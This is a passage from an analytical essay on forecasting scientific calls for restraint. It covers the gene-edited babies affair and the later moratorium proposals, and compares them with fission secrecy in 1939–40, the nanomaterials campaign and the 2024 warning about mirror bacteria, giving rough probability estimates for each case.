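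| Stephen Quake of Stanford, He's former supervisor | Knew of the plans early and of the pregnancy in April 2018 | Said he advised against it, then urged He to seek proper approval |
| Steve Lombardi, a business consultant | Heard of the plans in August 2017 | Raised the ethics but looked for investors |
| Matthew Porteus of Stanford, a co-author of the 2017 Academies report | Heard in January 2018 that an ethics panel had approved the study | Objected angrily and assumed he had dissuaded He |
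| Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate | Received news of the pregnancy by email in April 2018 | Criticised the experiment and asked not to hear more |

The bioethicist William Hurlbut also knew that He Jiankui wanted to do the experiment and tried to slow him down, unaware that the trial had already started. Two unnamed sources told Cohen that Pei Duanqing, who had helped to write the 2017 report and was helping to organise the next summit, learned of the implanted embryos a few months before the news broke. Doudna found out only in the week it broke.

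Most of these people disapproved and told He so, but none is known to have warned the public. Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, noted that some defended their silence by saying they had been unsure what He intended. They also had no obvious place to report him. Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020), in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*, proposed creating one.

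The silence is rough evidence of how often insiders expose a breach. If each of 60 people had an independent 5% chance of going public, the chance that all would keep quiet would be 0.95^60, or about 5%, so each person's chance was probably lower. The calculation is crude, because He chose whom to tell, many people only suspected something, and some learned late. Still, it suggests that forecasters should not assume people will enforce a norm just because they believe in it.

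### Who expected a breach

Several people had warned that someone might go ahead with germline editing. Wade (2015) reported in the *New York Times* that Baltimore's group feared some physicians "may push ahead" before anyone could assess the technique's safety. In December 2015, *Human Germline CRISPR-Cas Modification*, a paper on how to regulate the technique, suggested that human trials might soon follow. In July 2017, when his own trial had already begun, He Jiankui told a CRISPR meeting at Cold Spring Harbor that germline editing was "going to happen in the near future" and urged caution because one failure might kill the field.

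None of these warnings gave a date or a probability, so they would have looked reasonable whether the first birth came in 2018 or 2030. The 2015 paper also covered trials in general, including those a government might have approved. The warnings show that careful people thought a breach was possible, but not how likely they thought it was. In 2019 Doudna said germline editing had become inevitable in 2015, when the first researcher used CRISPR on a human embryo. She may be right, but she said it after the birth, when Fischhoff's experiments suggest germline editing would easily have seemed inevitable.

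Some better evidence became public in 2016, when the New York fertility doctor John Zhang announced a baby conceived with mitochondrial DNA from a donor's egg. He had done the procedure in Mexico because the United States did not allow it. This showed that at least one capable doctor would cross a border to avoid a rule. Many fertility clinics and molecular biologists also already had, between them, the skills needed to edit an embryo. A careful outsider in 2017 might have put the chance of an edited baby within ten years above 50%, but the chance in any particular year below 10%.

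An outsider would have learned little about He's plans by watching him. At a small meeting in California in January 2017, he said that creating edited humans before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later, his application to a hospital ethics committee was ready. Doudna heard the January talk and had no inkling of his plans, partly because he was little known and had published less than she would have expected of a pioneer in this area.

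The historian Benjamin Hurlbut, William's son, argued that the 2017 report had contributed to He's experiment by failing to draw a clear line. Richard Hynes and Alta Charo, who helped write the report, rejected this. Hynes said that reading it as a licence strained the facts, and Charo doubted that He would have stopped if the committee had asked for a moratorium. The timing partly supports them, because He was already testing CCR5 edits before the report came out. But when Charo asked him in Hong Kong about the criteria in the two reports, he told her he had complied with all of them. The report's vague wording may have made it easier for him to justify going ahead, though the committee probably did not give him the idea.

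### From the Hong Kong summit to the call of March 2019

He Jiankui planned to announce the births with a published paper, after a second international summit in Hong Kong. The plan failed on 26 November 2018, the day before the summit. The journalist Antonio Regalado found details of the trial in a Chinese registry and reported that researchers were implanting edited embryos. The Associated Press then revealed the twins' birth. More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a statement calling the work "crazy". Baltimore, who co-chaired the summit, told He in front of the audience that the scientific community had failed to regulate itself. On 29 November the Chinese government ordered He's team to stop work (*Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2018).

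The summit's organising committee declined to call for a ban, even though its members had just seen He Jiankui break the norm very publicly. The committee included some of the people best placed to propose a moratorium.

Fifteen weeks later, on 13 March 2019, a different group, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical germline editing. They included Eric Lander of the Broad Institute, the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, and Berg. Berg's committee had asked scientists in 1974 to stop a class of experiments, but the 2019 proposal allowed research on edited embryos to continue if nobody transferred them to a uterus. It also allowed the editing of somatic cells.

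Their proposal was addressed mainly to governments. Each would publicly pledge to allow no clinical germline editing for a fixed period, for which they suggested five years. After that a country could keep its ban or permit a particular use, provided that it first:

- gave public notice, perhaps two years ahead, and consulted other countries;
- decided after an open evaluation that the use was justified on technical, medical and ethical grounds;
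- judged that there was broad consensus in its own society, both on germline editing in general and on the particular use.

An international body, perhaps under WHO, would organise the consultations and publish regular reports.

The 18 signatories preferred pledges to a treaty because they thought a treaty too rigid. An attempt through UNESCO to outlaw human cloning had failed partly because countries could not agree whether to treat cloning to make a baby differently from cloning to make tissue for a patient. They also thought few families would lose much by waiting. Most couples who know they risk passing on a severe disease can already use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and choose an unaffected embryo. Only a tiny number of couples, those whose embryos would all inherit the disease, would need editing to have healthy children related to both parents.

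Francis Collins, still NIH's director, endorsed the call in the same issue. The national academies' position is less clear. Yeager, in *Scientists Push for a Moratorium on Human Germline Editing*, reported that the US academies and Britain's Royal Society supported the proposed prohibition. But Cohen, in *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists*, noted that a letter in that issue setting out the US academies' plans did not mention a moratorium. They had committed to a commission to study the subject, so it is safer not to count them as supporters.

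### Objections and replies

Baltimore agreed that germline editing was not yet safe or medically justified, but he saw no need for a moratorium. He had called a ban "draconian" and complained that the *Nature* group was reducing the issue to semantics. Berg signed and Baltimore objected, so even the organisers of Asilomar disagreed about a moratorium in 2019. Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, said that a global ban already existed in effect because so many countries had laws against the practice. She worried that the word "moratorium" would cause confusion and that researchers might lose their funding as a result.

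Lander conceded O'Neill's main point. He told Cohen that something like a moratorium was already in place, that scientists should "embrace the M-word", and that arguing over it was boring. His group wanted countries to agree on how to decide what came next. The reply is fair, but it also helps explain why the call did not spread. If germline editing was already off limits almost everywhere, a government gained little by pledging to keep it so, and would have taken on a duty to consult other countries before changing its mind.

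Doudna had backed the 2015 appeal but did not sign the 2019 call for a moratorium. She told Scientific American that the time for a moratorium had passed and that international requirements were needed, with consequences for anyone who broke them. Jin-Soo Kim of Seoul National University likewise thought that investigating and punishing He would do more than a moratorium to prevent a repeat. Lander answered that nobody could jail a country, but other countries could shame it. The prospect of shame had not deterred He Jiankui, who seems to have expected admiration.

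The most damaging objection to a moratorium was that it would not have stopped He Jiankui. Critics quoted in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* said He had acted in secret and against a clear consensus. Charo likewise asked whether her committee's report could have stopped him. The evidence about He supports the critics, since he ignored Porteus and Mello and contradicted his own words in California.

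But other people might have acted differently. One reason the *Nature* group gave for a moratorium was that scientists who knew about the work had failed to stop it, and the group asked researchers and clinics to pledge to report any unsanctioned attempt. An explicit ban might have led Quake to do more than urge proper approval, or Porteus to ask someone in China whether He had really given up. A few emails raising concerns with the right officials in early 2018 could have ended the trial before the successful pregnancy began, though nobody can be sure.

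### What governments and expert bodies did

No global moratorium followed, whether binding or based on the pledges that Lander's group had proposed. In China, a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and the legislature later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong 2025), a summary of a talk by the Stanford lawyer Hank Greely, mentions the change in the law. The US Congress kept renewing its ban.

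WHO set up an expert committee in December 2018, according to Stammzellen.NRW's *Call for Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing Published* (2019). At its first meeting, in March 2019, the committee asked for an international registry of gene-editing studies and wanted journals to refuse unregistered work, The Transmitter reported. In September 2020, the academies' commission advised against any pregnancy with edited embryos until scientists could make precise changes reliably, and described the narrow circumstances in which a country might allow the first ones. WHO's committee followed in 2021 with advice on registries, oversight and ways to report dangerous work. Neither body proposed a fixed period without any clinical use.

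The scandal also did less damage to gene editing than some scientists had feared. Lanphier's group had expected a public outcry to endanger somatic treatments, and He Jiankui had warned that one failure might kill the field. Chinese researchers said the affair affected their work, but in 2023 the FDA approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, and by 2026 others were in trials. A prediction in 2015 that an edited baby would cause a general retreat from the technology would have been wrong.

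### The four questions in October and December 2018

By October 2018 He Jiankui had already broken the norm, but the public did not know. The table gives rough probabilities for an outsider, for someone who knew about the pregnancy, and for any careful observer in mid-December, after the news.

| Outcome | Outsider, October | Insider, October | Anyone, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public learns of a baby from an edited embryo by the end of 2019 | 8% | 95% | Known |
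| At least five researchers publicly call for a new global moratorium by the end of 2019 | 10% | 60% | 85% |
| China tightens its rules by the end of 2021 | 20% | 70% | 95% |
| Most major research countries adopt a joint moratorium by the end of 2021 | 1% | 3% | 4% |

The gap between insiders and outsiders is wider here than in 1974 or 2014, because the insiders in October knew of something that had already happened. They could also reasonably have expected the news to come out within about three months, because He Jiankui intended to publish and was already talking to at least one news organisation. The Associated Press photographed him at an interview in Shenzhen on 10 October.

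By December 2018, a call for a moratorium was easy to foresee. Scientists had issued appeals in 2015 over embryos in a dish, and births were far more alarming. The timing was also fairly predictable, since WHO and the academies were starting work and anyone who wanted to influence them had reason to speak early in 2019. It was harder to guess who would issue the call, because Baltimore and Doudna, leaders of the 2015 group, had just helped run a summit that declined to ask for a ban.

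The same evidence made a formal moratorium look unlikely. Unlike the 1974 pause, it required governments to act together. The attempt to ban cloning had failed, many countries already had laws, and the summit organisers had turned down the idea during the week when it should have been most attractive. China was more likely to act because the scandal had embarrassed its government, which could change its own rules without anyone else's agreement. Asking which bodies could act alone was therefore more useful than predicting "a strong response", which would have been half right.

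After December, it was uncertain whether other researchers would comply. He Jiankui had shown that the procedure was possible, but his university had disowned the experiment and the government had ordered his team to stop. An observer might have given a 20% chance that another researcher's edited baby would become public by the end of 2021. No such case has become public, and McCarthy (2026), in *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*, still described He as the only researcher known to have engineered embryos for implantation. He wanted publicity, but a clinic serving rich clients abroad might keep edited births secret, so this record may be less reassuring than it looks.

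Duration was the easiest of the four to forecast, at least in countries with legal bans. Those bans did not depend on scientists' agreement, and few politicians would want to be seen legalising designer babies. A careful observer could have given a 90% chance that both China and the United States would still forbid clinical use five years later. The duration of the voluntary five-year period was harder to forecast. If governments had adopted it in March 2019, it would have expired in March 2024, with no guarantee that any of them would extend it.

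### The call of 2025 and the companies

On 27 May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on human germline editing. The Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) traced the call to a conference in Washington that March. According to ISCT (2025), the organisations gave three reasons: too little evidence of safety, few patients who would need germline editing when other treatments were improving quickly, and no global agreement on the ethics. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* pointed out that the call has no legal force.

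The length of the proposed moratorium was more surprising than its source. Lanphier had spoken for the Alliance in 2015, and its members still made somatic treatments that could suffer if the public confused them with embryo editing. The members also gave up little by calling for a halt to embryo editing, since they did not do it.

Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reported that three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, which might actually have something to give up by holding back, hoped to develop embryo editing and possibly use it in pregnancies. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who had studied embryo editing for six years, told Undark that he had seen no sign of anyone pushing it towards the clinic until 2025, when several did at once. In November 2025 the three societies repeated their call, and ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms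 Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) cited news of these commercial efforts as a reason.

Preventive is the best funded of the companies whose finances are known. Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article that drew on reports in the *Wall Street Journal* and *The Independent*, put the company's funding at $30 million and said it was considering doing early research in the United Arab Emirates. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, said the company had no current plans to implant embryos and would publish its results before considering trials.

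Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics in New York. In its launch statement, the company described itself as solely focused on research, working only in the United States and under independent ethical review. But Tie wants the work to lead to babies. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reported that she hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift its ban. Tie had a personal connection with He after his release but says he has no role in the company.

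There is some demand for embryo editing, though it is small. NPR interviewed Nicole and Asaf Ezra, a couple who had invested in Origin and donated three embryos. Nicole carries a mutation that causes colorectal cancer. Several rounds of IVF had produced one embryo without it, and she miscarried. Lander's group had considered such cases in 2019 but thought better IVF might help these couples more safely than editing. Greely, quoted in TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*, still thought the technique would help only a very small fraction of patients.

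The technical case for waiting has weakened since 2018 but has not disappeared. Newer methods such as base editing, which rewrites single letters of DNA, are more accurate than the tool He Jiankui used. In June 2026, researchers at Columbia University reported base editing in early human embryos. TecnoAndroid described the technique's precision as remarkable, while a Chemical & Engineering News headline listed on ISCT's news page read "Base editing in human embryos fixes some mutations and creates others". Both descriptions can be true, but the second matters more because a child would carry every unintended change for life.

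Some earlier advocates of restraint were still arguing for it. Fyodor Urnov, Lanphier's co-author in 2015, told NPR that he did not believe the companies were honest about their motives, and said they were really in the business of improving babies. In August, Smith and Hunt (2026) repeated in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* the case for a moratorium of at least ten years. Ten years from then would end more than a year after the period the societies had called for in 2025. A moratorium that nobody has adopted has no fixed start date, so its supporters can keep moving the end date.

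In late 2026 the laws in the United States and China still stood, but their enforcement had gaps. In July, *Science* and Retraction Watch revealed that a girl had died the previous year in a somatic editing trial in Shanghai. The hospital's ethics board had linked her death to the treatment, and the researchers had not made the death public. China had tightened its rules after the He affair, but journalists again exposed the problem. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* reported that the authorities had dismissed two researchers in November. Charo, who had questioned He over dinner in Hong Kong, told NPR that she now worried about clinics offering embryo editing in countries with looser rules. American and Chinese bans would not close such clinics, and their patients would have good reason to keep quiet.

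## Other calls for restraint and their outcomes

Signs such as private worry, a letter to a journal or a laboratory accident came before the famous biology cases, but the same signs may have appeared in many other fields where no restraint followed. Studying only the cases in which restraint occurred is what social scientists call selecting on the outcome.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a hundred fields each went through one episode of serious concern about a new line of work.

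| | Work stopped | Work went on |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers warned in public | 5 | 45 |
| Researchers gave no public warning | 0 | 50 |

Someone who studied only the five stops would find a public warning before every one of them and might conclude that warnings predict restraint. But a forecaster who sees a warning should expect a stop in only 5 cases out of 50, or 10%, when the base rate is 5%. If R stands for restraint and W for the warning sign, then

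P(R | W) = P(R) × P(W | R) / P(W).

P(W | R) cannot be more than 1, so a sign that appears in half of all episodes can raise the probability of restraint to at most twice the base rate, even if it came before every famous stop. More research on Asilomar would improve the estimate of P(W | R), but P(W) depends mostly on episodes that historians have ignored.

Sundaram (2023) noted in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that people have called for an "Asilomar Moment" in nanotechnology, geoengineering and AI, and thought Asilomar's standing as the model case showed how poorly we understand scientific self-governance. To find out which signs predict restraint, a forecaster needs cases in which similar signs preceded different outcomes, such as the physicists' attempt to keep nuclear fission secret, the campaign against nanomaterials and the warning about mirror bacteria. Three cases picked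 for their variety can't supply a base rate, but they can show that a sign is less informative than it looks.

### Fission secrecy in 1939 and 1940

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, which releases more neutrons that split more nuclei. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about chain reactions in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses private papers and interviews to reconstruct how he tried to keep the subject out of print. In 1935 he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Britain's leading physicists thought, correctly, that the version of the reaction he then had in mind wouldn't work, and they considered secrecy alien to science. Szilard predicted that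 many people would consider it premature to act until it was too late.

News of uranium fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play the possibility down. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. In his recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard said he had told Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. The letter sounds more tentative in Weart's summary, in which Szilard wrote that perhaps physicists should take steps to prevent publication, that they had reached no definite conclusions, and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own work on fission but not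 secrecy. After weeks without a cable, Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published evidence that fission does release neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. When he learned of the French paper, he thought there was no longer a secret to keep. He left the decision to George Pegram, a senior colleague, who took some time to decide.

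Meanwhile Szilard's friends won over most of the people they needed. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf cabled one of Joliot's collaborators, proposing that physicists still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr agreed to help, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. A group in Washington that had also seen neutrons from uranium promised to withhold its future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined the effort, which left the French as the main group yet to agree.

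Joliot replied in early April that he preferred to publish. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he and his colleagues also had practical reasons. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. An American press release had also misled them into thinking that the Washington group had already announced their result. On 22 April they published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments. Pegram, who did not know how many people had agreed to the plan, decided that secrecy was hopeless.

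Weart thought the plan had very nearly succeeded, which seems generous. The first French result was already in print, and German physicists understood why neutrons mattered. Private copies of papers would have been circulating in at least four countries. Joliot's agreement might have gained some months, but probably not lasting secrecy.

In the US government's official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Smyth included Fermi in the small group behind the early efforts to restrict publication and win government support. He wrote that leading American and British physicists agreed to the restriction and that Joliot, in France, refused. Fermi had in fact resisted the restriction from the first day, so Smyth's account gives the false impression that Joliot alone broke a consensus.

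After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Americans mostly carried on. In April 1940 an admiral at a meeting of the government's uranium committee suggested that the physicists might censor themselves, and the government did nothing more. For several months American secrecy depended largely on Szilard's powers of persuasion, and three papers show how easily it could have failed:

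- Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, and kept it secret only after Pegram asked too. German scientists later got the measurement wrong and abandoned carbon.
- Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper predicting the element later named plutonium and how to make it. Szilard persuaded him to delay it by implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way. The government had no such effort.
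- Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published the first step of Turner's route on 15 June 1940. They had not seen any connection with fission, so it had not occurred to them to hold the paper back.

Protests over the McMillan and Abelson paper helped settle the matter. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had recently joined the National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academy of Sciences. Around the beginning of June he had persuaded it to set up a committee on publications, and he began writing to journal editors on his own initiative. Under his scheme, editors sent papers on fission to his committee, which passed sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. He expected to publish these papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled what Americans published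 on fission, well over a year before the United States entered the war. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

Szilard was just as worried in April 1939, when his plan failed, as in June 1940, when Breit's succeeded, so a forecaster could have learned little about the result from the strength of his warnings. By then Germany had defeated France, and the request came from a committee of the Academy, went through the few journals that mattered, and protected authors' claims to have been first. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke likewise singled out support from journals and eminent scientists as making such efforts more likely.

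Nearly four years passed between Szilard's 1935 proposal and his approach to Fermi and Joliot. He never made a public call, because announcing the danger would have defeated the purpose. An insider who knew about the 1935 proposal could have been confident that Szilard would ask again once somebody found a suitable element, but could not have predicted that this would happen in the winter of 1938–39. Other scientists were much less likely to comply. Given Fermi's answer and Joliot's head start, an insider in February 1939 could fairly have put the chance that the main laboratories outside the dictatorships would be withholding results by the summer at 10%. After September, an insider could have raised the chance of American secrecy within a year to about 50%.

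It was easier to judge how long the secrecy would last, because the war was the reason for it. According to Slashdot's *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*, a digest of an article in *Physical Review Focus*, the *Physical Review* published the discovery of plutonium several months after the bombing of Nagasaki, more than five years after Breit started his scheme. By then the government ran the research, and it wrote the restrictions into law in 1946, as Loke noted.

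### The call for a moratorium on nanomaterials

In 2002 ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation known for campaigning against genetically modified crops, asked governments to halt the commercial production of new nanomaterials. These materials have engineered structures a few billionths of a metre across, and familiar substances can behave differently at that scale. Only months earlier, also in 2002, researchers had reported that some engineered particles could enter cells and collect in the organs of laboratory animals. There was hardly a private stage before the call, since a campaign group exists to publicise its concerns. ETC Group repeated the call in a longer report in January 2003.

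A forecaster who had studied the recombinant DNA moratorium would have recognised several of the same signs in nanotechnology. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had argued in 2000 that people should give up some lines of research, including parts of nanotechnology. The early results were disturbing, and nobody knew how large the hazard was. In 2004 two British academies, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, advised laboratories and factories to treat engineered nanoparticles as if they were hazardous and to keep them out of the environment as far as possible, but did not support a moratorium.

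In the spring of 2006, about a hundred people in Germany reported breathing trouble and other symptoms after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. ETC Group renewed its call for a halt, but governments had not ordered one by the time officials found that the spray contained no nanoparticles.

Loke suggested that self-governance failed in nanotechnology because the threat was not salient enough. That may be partly right, but Loke spent only an hour or two reviewing each case, and the Magic Nano scare was salient while it lasted. Who was asking probably mattered more. Berg and his colleagues worked on recombinant DNA and asked their peers to join them in stopping. ETC Group made no nanomaterials, so it had nothing to give up, and no comparable group of leading nanoscientists took up its call.

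The request was also much harder to grant. Berg's committee could name two types of experiment, whereas "nanomaterial" describes a size and covers ingredients in sunscreens, tyres and electronics, whose hazards mostly have little in common. Companies were already selling such products, and the US government had recently made nanotechnology a research priority. A general halt would have been very expensive and would have stopped much work that nobody thought dangerous.

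The field adopted voluntary codes instead. The chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense published a framework for assessing the risks of nanomaterials in 2007. In 2008 the European Commission issued a code of conduct for researchers, and a group of British scientists, investors and companies produced one for business. These codes called for assessing and disclosing risks, which is much easier to accept than stopping. Even so, participation could be poor. When the British government asked organisations to report voluntarily on the nanomaterials they made or used, it received only about a dozen submissions in two years.

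An observer in 2001 who knew ETC Group's record could reasonably have expected it to call for a moratorium within a few years, but could not have predicted the month. By early 2003 the same observer should have given a general halt within five years a chance of perhaps 1%, and voluntary codes about 80%. No halt occurred, so there was no duration to predict. The call was the easiest part to predict, but it was poor evidence that a halt would follow, because campaign groups ask for moratoria far more often than fields adopt them.

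### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed versions, and living things use almost entirely one version of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite versions. Immune systems and microbial predators recognise molecules largely by shape, so they might fail to stop such an organism if it escaped. In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries warned in *Science* that nobody should create one. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, they included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. A 299-page technical report set out the evidence. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reported that some of the scientists had worked on creating mirror life before deciding against it.

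Similar earlier warnings had no effect on the field. In *Opening remarks* to a National Academies workshop, Smith (2025) cited a 1992 letter in *Science* whose author pointed out that mirror life would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life, and urged would-be makers of it to think this through before they started. A *Wired* article made much the same point in 2010. Anyone who took these warnings as a sign of coming restraint would have waited 32 years after the letter, or 14 years after the article.

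The private stage was short by comparison. Noema reported that the scientists had discussed the danger in small meetings for some time. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*, a digest of a news story, said that dozens of experts then worked on the assessment for months. A reasonable guess is that about a year passed between the first serious private concern and publication, though it could have been two. The ethicist Laurie Zoloth was horrified when John Glass, one of the group's co-chairs, told her about the danger only a few weeks before everyone else heard.

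The authors asked for less than some summaries suggest. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* described their article as a call for a moratorium, but there was no experiment under way to interrupt. According to Smith, the authors wanted work on mirror molecules for medicine and on ordinary synthetic cells to continue. They wanted no one to create mirror bacteria given what scientists then knew, and they wanted researchers to study the risks in ways that brought such organisms no closer. They also wanted a discussion of how to govern the technologies that might lead to mirror bacteria. They estimated that a mirror bacterium was ten to thirty years away. Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (November 2026) gave the same range and confirmed that mirror life still did not exist.

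#### The response of funders, academies and governments

During 2025 the authors took their case to other scientists at meetings including a June conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, a workshop in Manchester and a September workshop at the National Academies in Washington. Two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, announced that they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms, according to Ecoticias, an environmental news site. It also reported that UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells.

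International bodies took similar positions in 2026. In February the World Health Organization advised drawing clear red lines around self-replicating mirror organisms while continuing research on useful mirror molecules, according to Ecoticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026). In March the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, BBC Science Focus reported. In their brief, as summarised by the United Nations University, they argued for agreeing on red lines well before mirror life became feasible.

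The US government took the firmest step in July 2026, when it banned federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban also covers creating mirror organisms, according to a footnote in ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026). In September, Huxiu reported that no government had yet banned mirror life by law and that scientists disagreed about whether any should.

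Some of this support is less independent than it looks. Eleven of the *Science* authors advise the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit set up to continue the discussion. The fund asked the National Academies to hold their workshop. It also provides the secretariat for an international group that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace convened to recommend ways of preventing mirror life. A forecaster who treated each meeting and working group as a separate sign of agreement would count the same people several times. The funding decisions are better evidence, because a funder that refuses a class of grants restricts its own actions.

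Speakers at the Washington workshop did not fully agree. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the workshop's published proceedings, lists points made by individual speakers rather than a consensus. One speaker thought there was too little evidence to assess the threat, and another thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing it. Others emphasised that mirror molecules offered large benefits and few risks. At a separate discussion, described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*, the organisers polled 125 participants, many of them from university biosafety programmes or federal oversight, and found differing views.

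#### How much of this was foreseeable

At the start of 2024, an outsider had no more reason than in 2011 to expect a call for restraint on mirror bacteria. No accident or new result prompted one, so from the outside, the chance that at least five researchers would publicly ask their colleagues not to make the bacteria that year was perhaps 1%. By the autumn, members of the working group could have put the chance above 95%, and they largely controlled when the call would be made.

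Some support from funders was also fairly predictable once the article appeared, because its author list was so strong and funders gave up so little by agreeing. Loke had argued that self-governance is more likely when a risk is already prominent, and was therefore pessimistic about relying on abstract arguments and distant dangers. The call for restraint on mirror bacteria and the first commitments that followed are a counterexample. But the people who made those commitments gave up only a distant possibility, unlike the biologists of 1974, who gave up experiments they could have done that month.

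Compliance is therefore hard to judge. The Biologist reported in early 2026 that the *Science* authors believed nobody was actively trying to make mirror bacteria. This may reflect a strong norm, or the task may be too difficult and expensive to have attracted anyone yet. In December 2024, an observer who knew nothing about the warning could have put the chance that no mirror bacterium would exist by 2030 at 99% or more. A better forecast would concern something the warning could change, such as whether a major funder will knowingly support a project whose stated aim is a mirror cell. A reasonable estimate of the chance of that happening within five years of the article is 5%.

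How long the restraint lasts will probably depend on where researchers draw the line. At the Washington workshop, the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that it might fall at the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. Such a ribosome could help chemists produce mirror molecules for medicine, which the scientists who issued the warning want to encourage. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* also called for limits on work aimed at mirror life while keeping useful mirror molecules available. If a laboratory comes close to making a mirror ribosome, stopping would mean giving up something valuable, and the scientists' present agreement about whole organisms will not settle whether the laboratory should stop.

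## What could have been known: the biology cases compared

Molecular biologists in 1974 and flu researchers in 2012 chose to stop some of their own experiments. In 2014 the US government withheld funding from a class of virus research. In 2019 no government took up the call for a five-year halt to clinical germline editing. The table shows how much warning there was in each case and what the outcome was.

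| | Recombinant DNA | Bird flu pause | Gain-of-function funding pause | Germline editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First private concern | June 1971, Pollack's call to Berg | 2011, exact date unclear | Unknown among officials; critics were already speaking publicly | Early 2015, rumours of edited embryos |
| First public sign | September 1973, Singer and Söll's letter | By December 2011, when the US government asked journals to omit details | December 2013, critics' letter to the European Commission | March 2015, two published appeals |
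| Trigger | Requests for Cohen's plasmid, winter 1973–74 | The ferret studies and the prospect of government action | Laboratory accidents, June and July 2014 | News of the twins, November 2018 |
| Call or decision | Committee agreed on a call in April 1974 and published it in July | Researchers announced a pause on 20 January 2012 | Government announced a pause on 17 October 2014 | Scientists called for a moratorium on 13 March 2019; governments did not adopt one |
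| Compliance | No known breach | The leading laboratories had signed | Near-automatic for new federal money, uncounted elsewhere; NIH exempted ten of 21 projects | He Jiankui had broken the earlier norm; no second case has become public |
| Duration | Seven months, until the planned conference; strict rules until late 1978 | About a year, against 60 days planned | 38 months, against nine planned | No global moratorium began; US and Chinese bans remain |

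The dates when people first became concerned in private are the least reliable. Historians know about Pollack's telephone call because Berg talked about it for decades, whereas the White House never said when its officials began to consider a funding pause. Later accounts also make the events seem more directed than they were. Slides from a talk by Baltimore at NIH (2022) list the Gordon Conference and the letter in *Science* under the heading "Path to Asilomar", although nobody in 1973 knew that these events would lead there.

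### The call and its date

A plausible hypothesis is that an observer could have predicted a call for restraint more easily than its date, and that the form and length of the restraint were hardest to predict. Part of this must be true, because a call in a particular month can't be more likely than a call at some point. A fairer test is to assume a call is coming and ask how closely an observer could have predicted its date.

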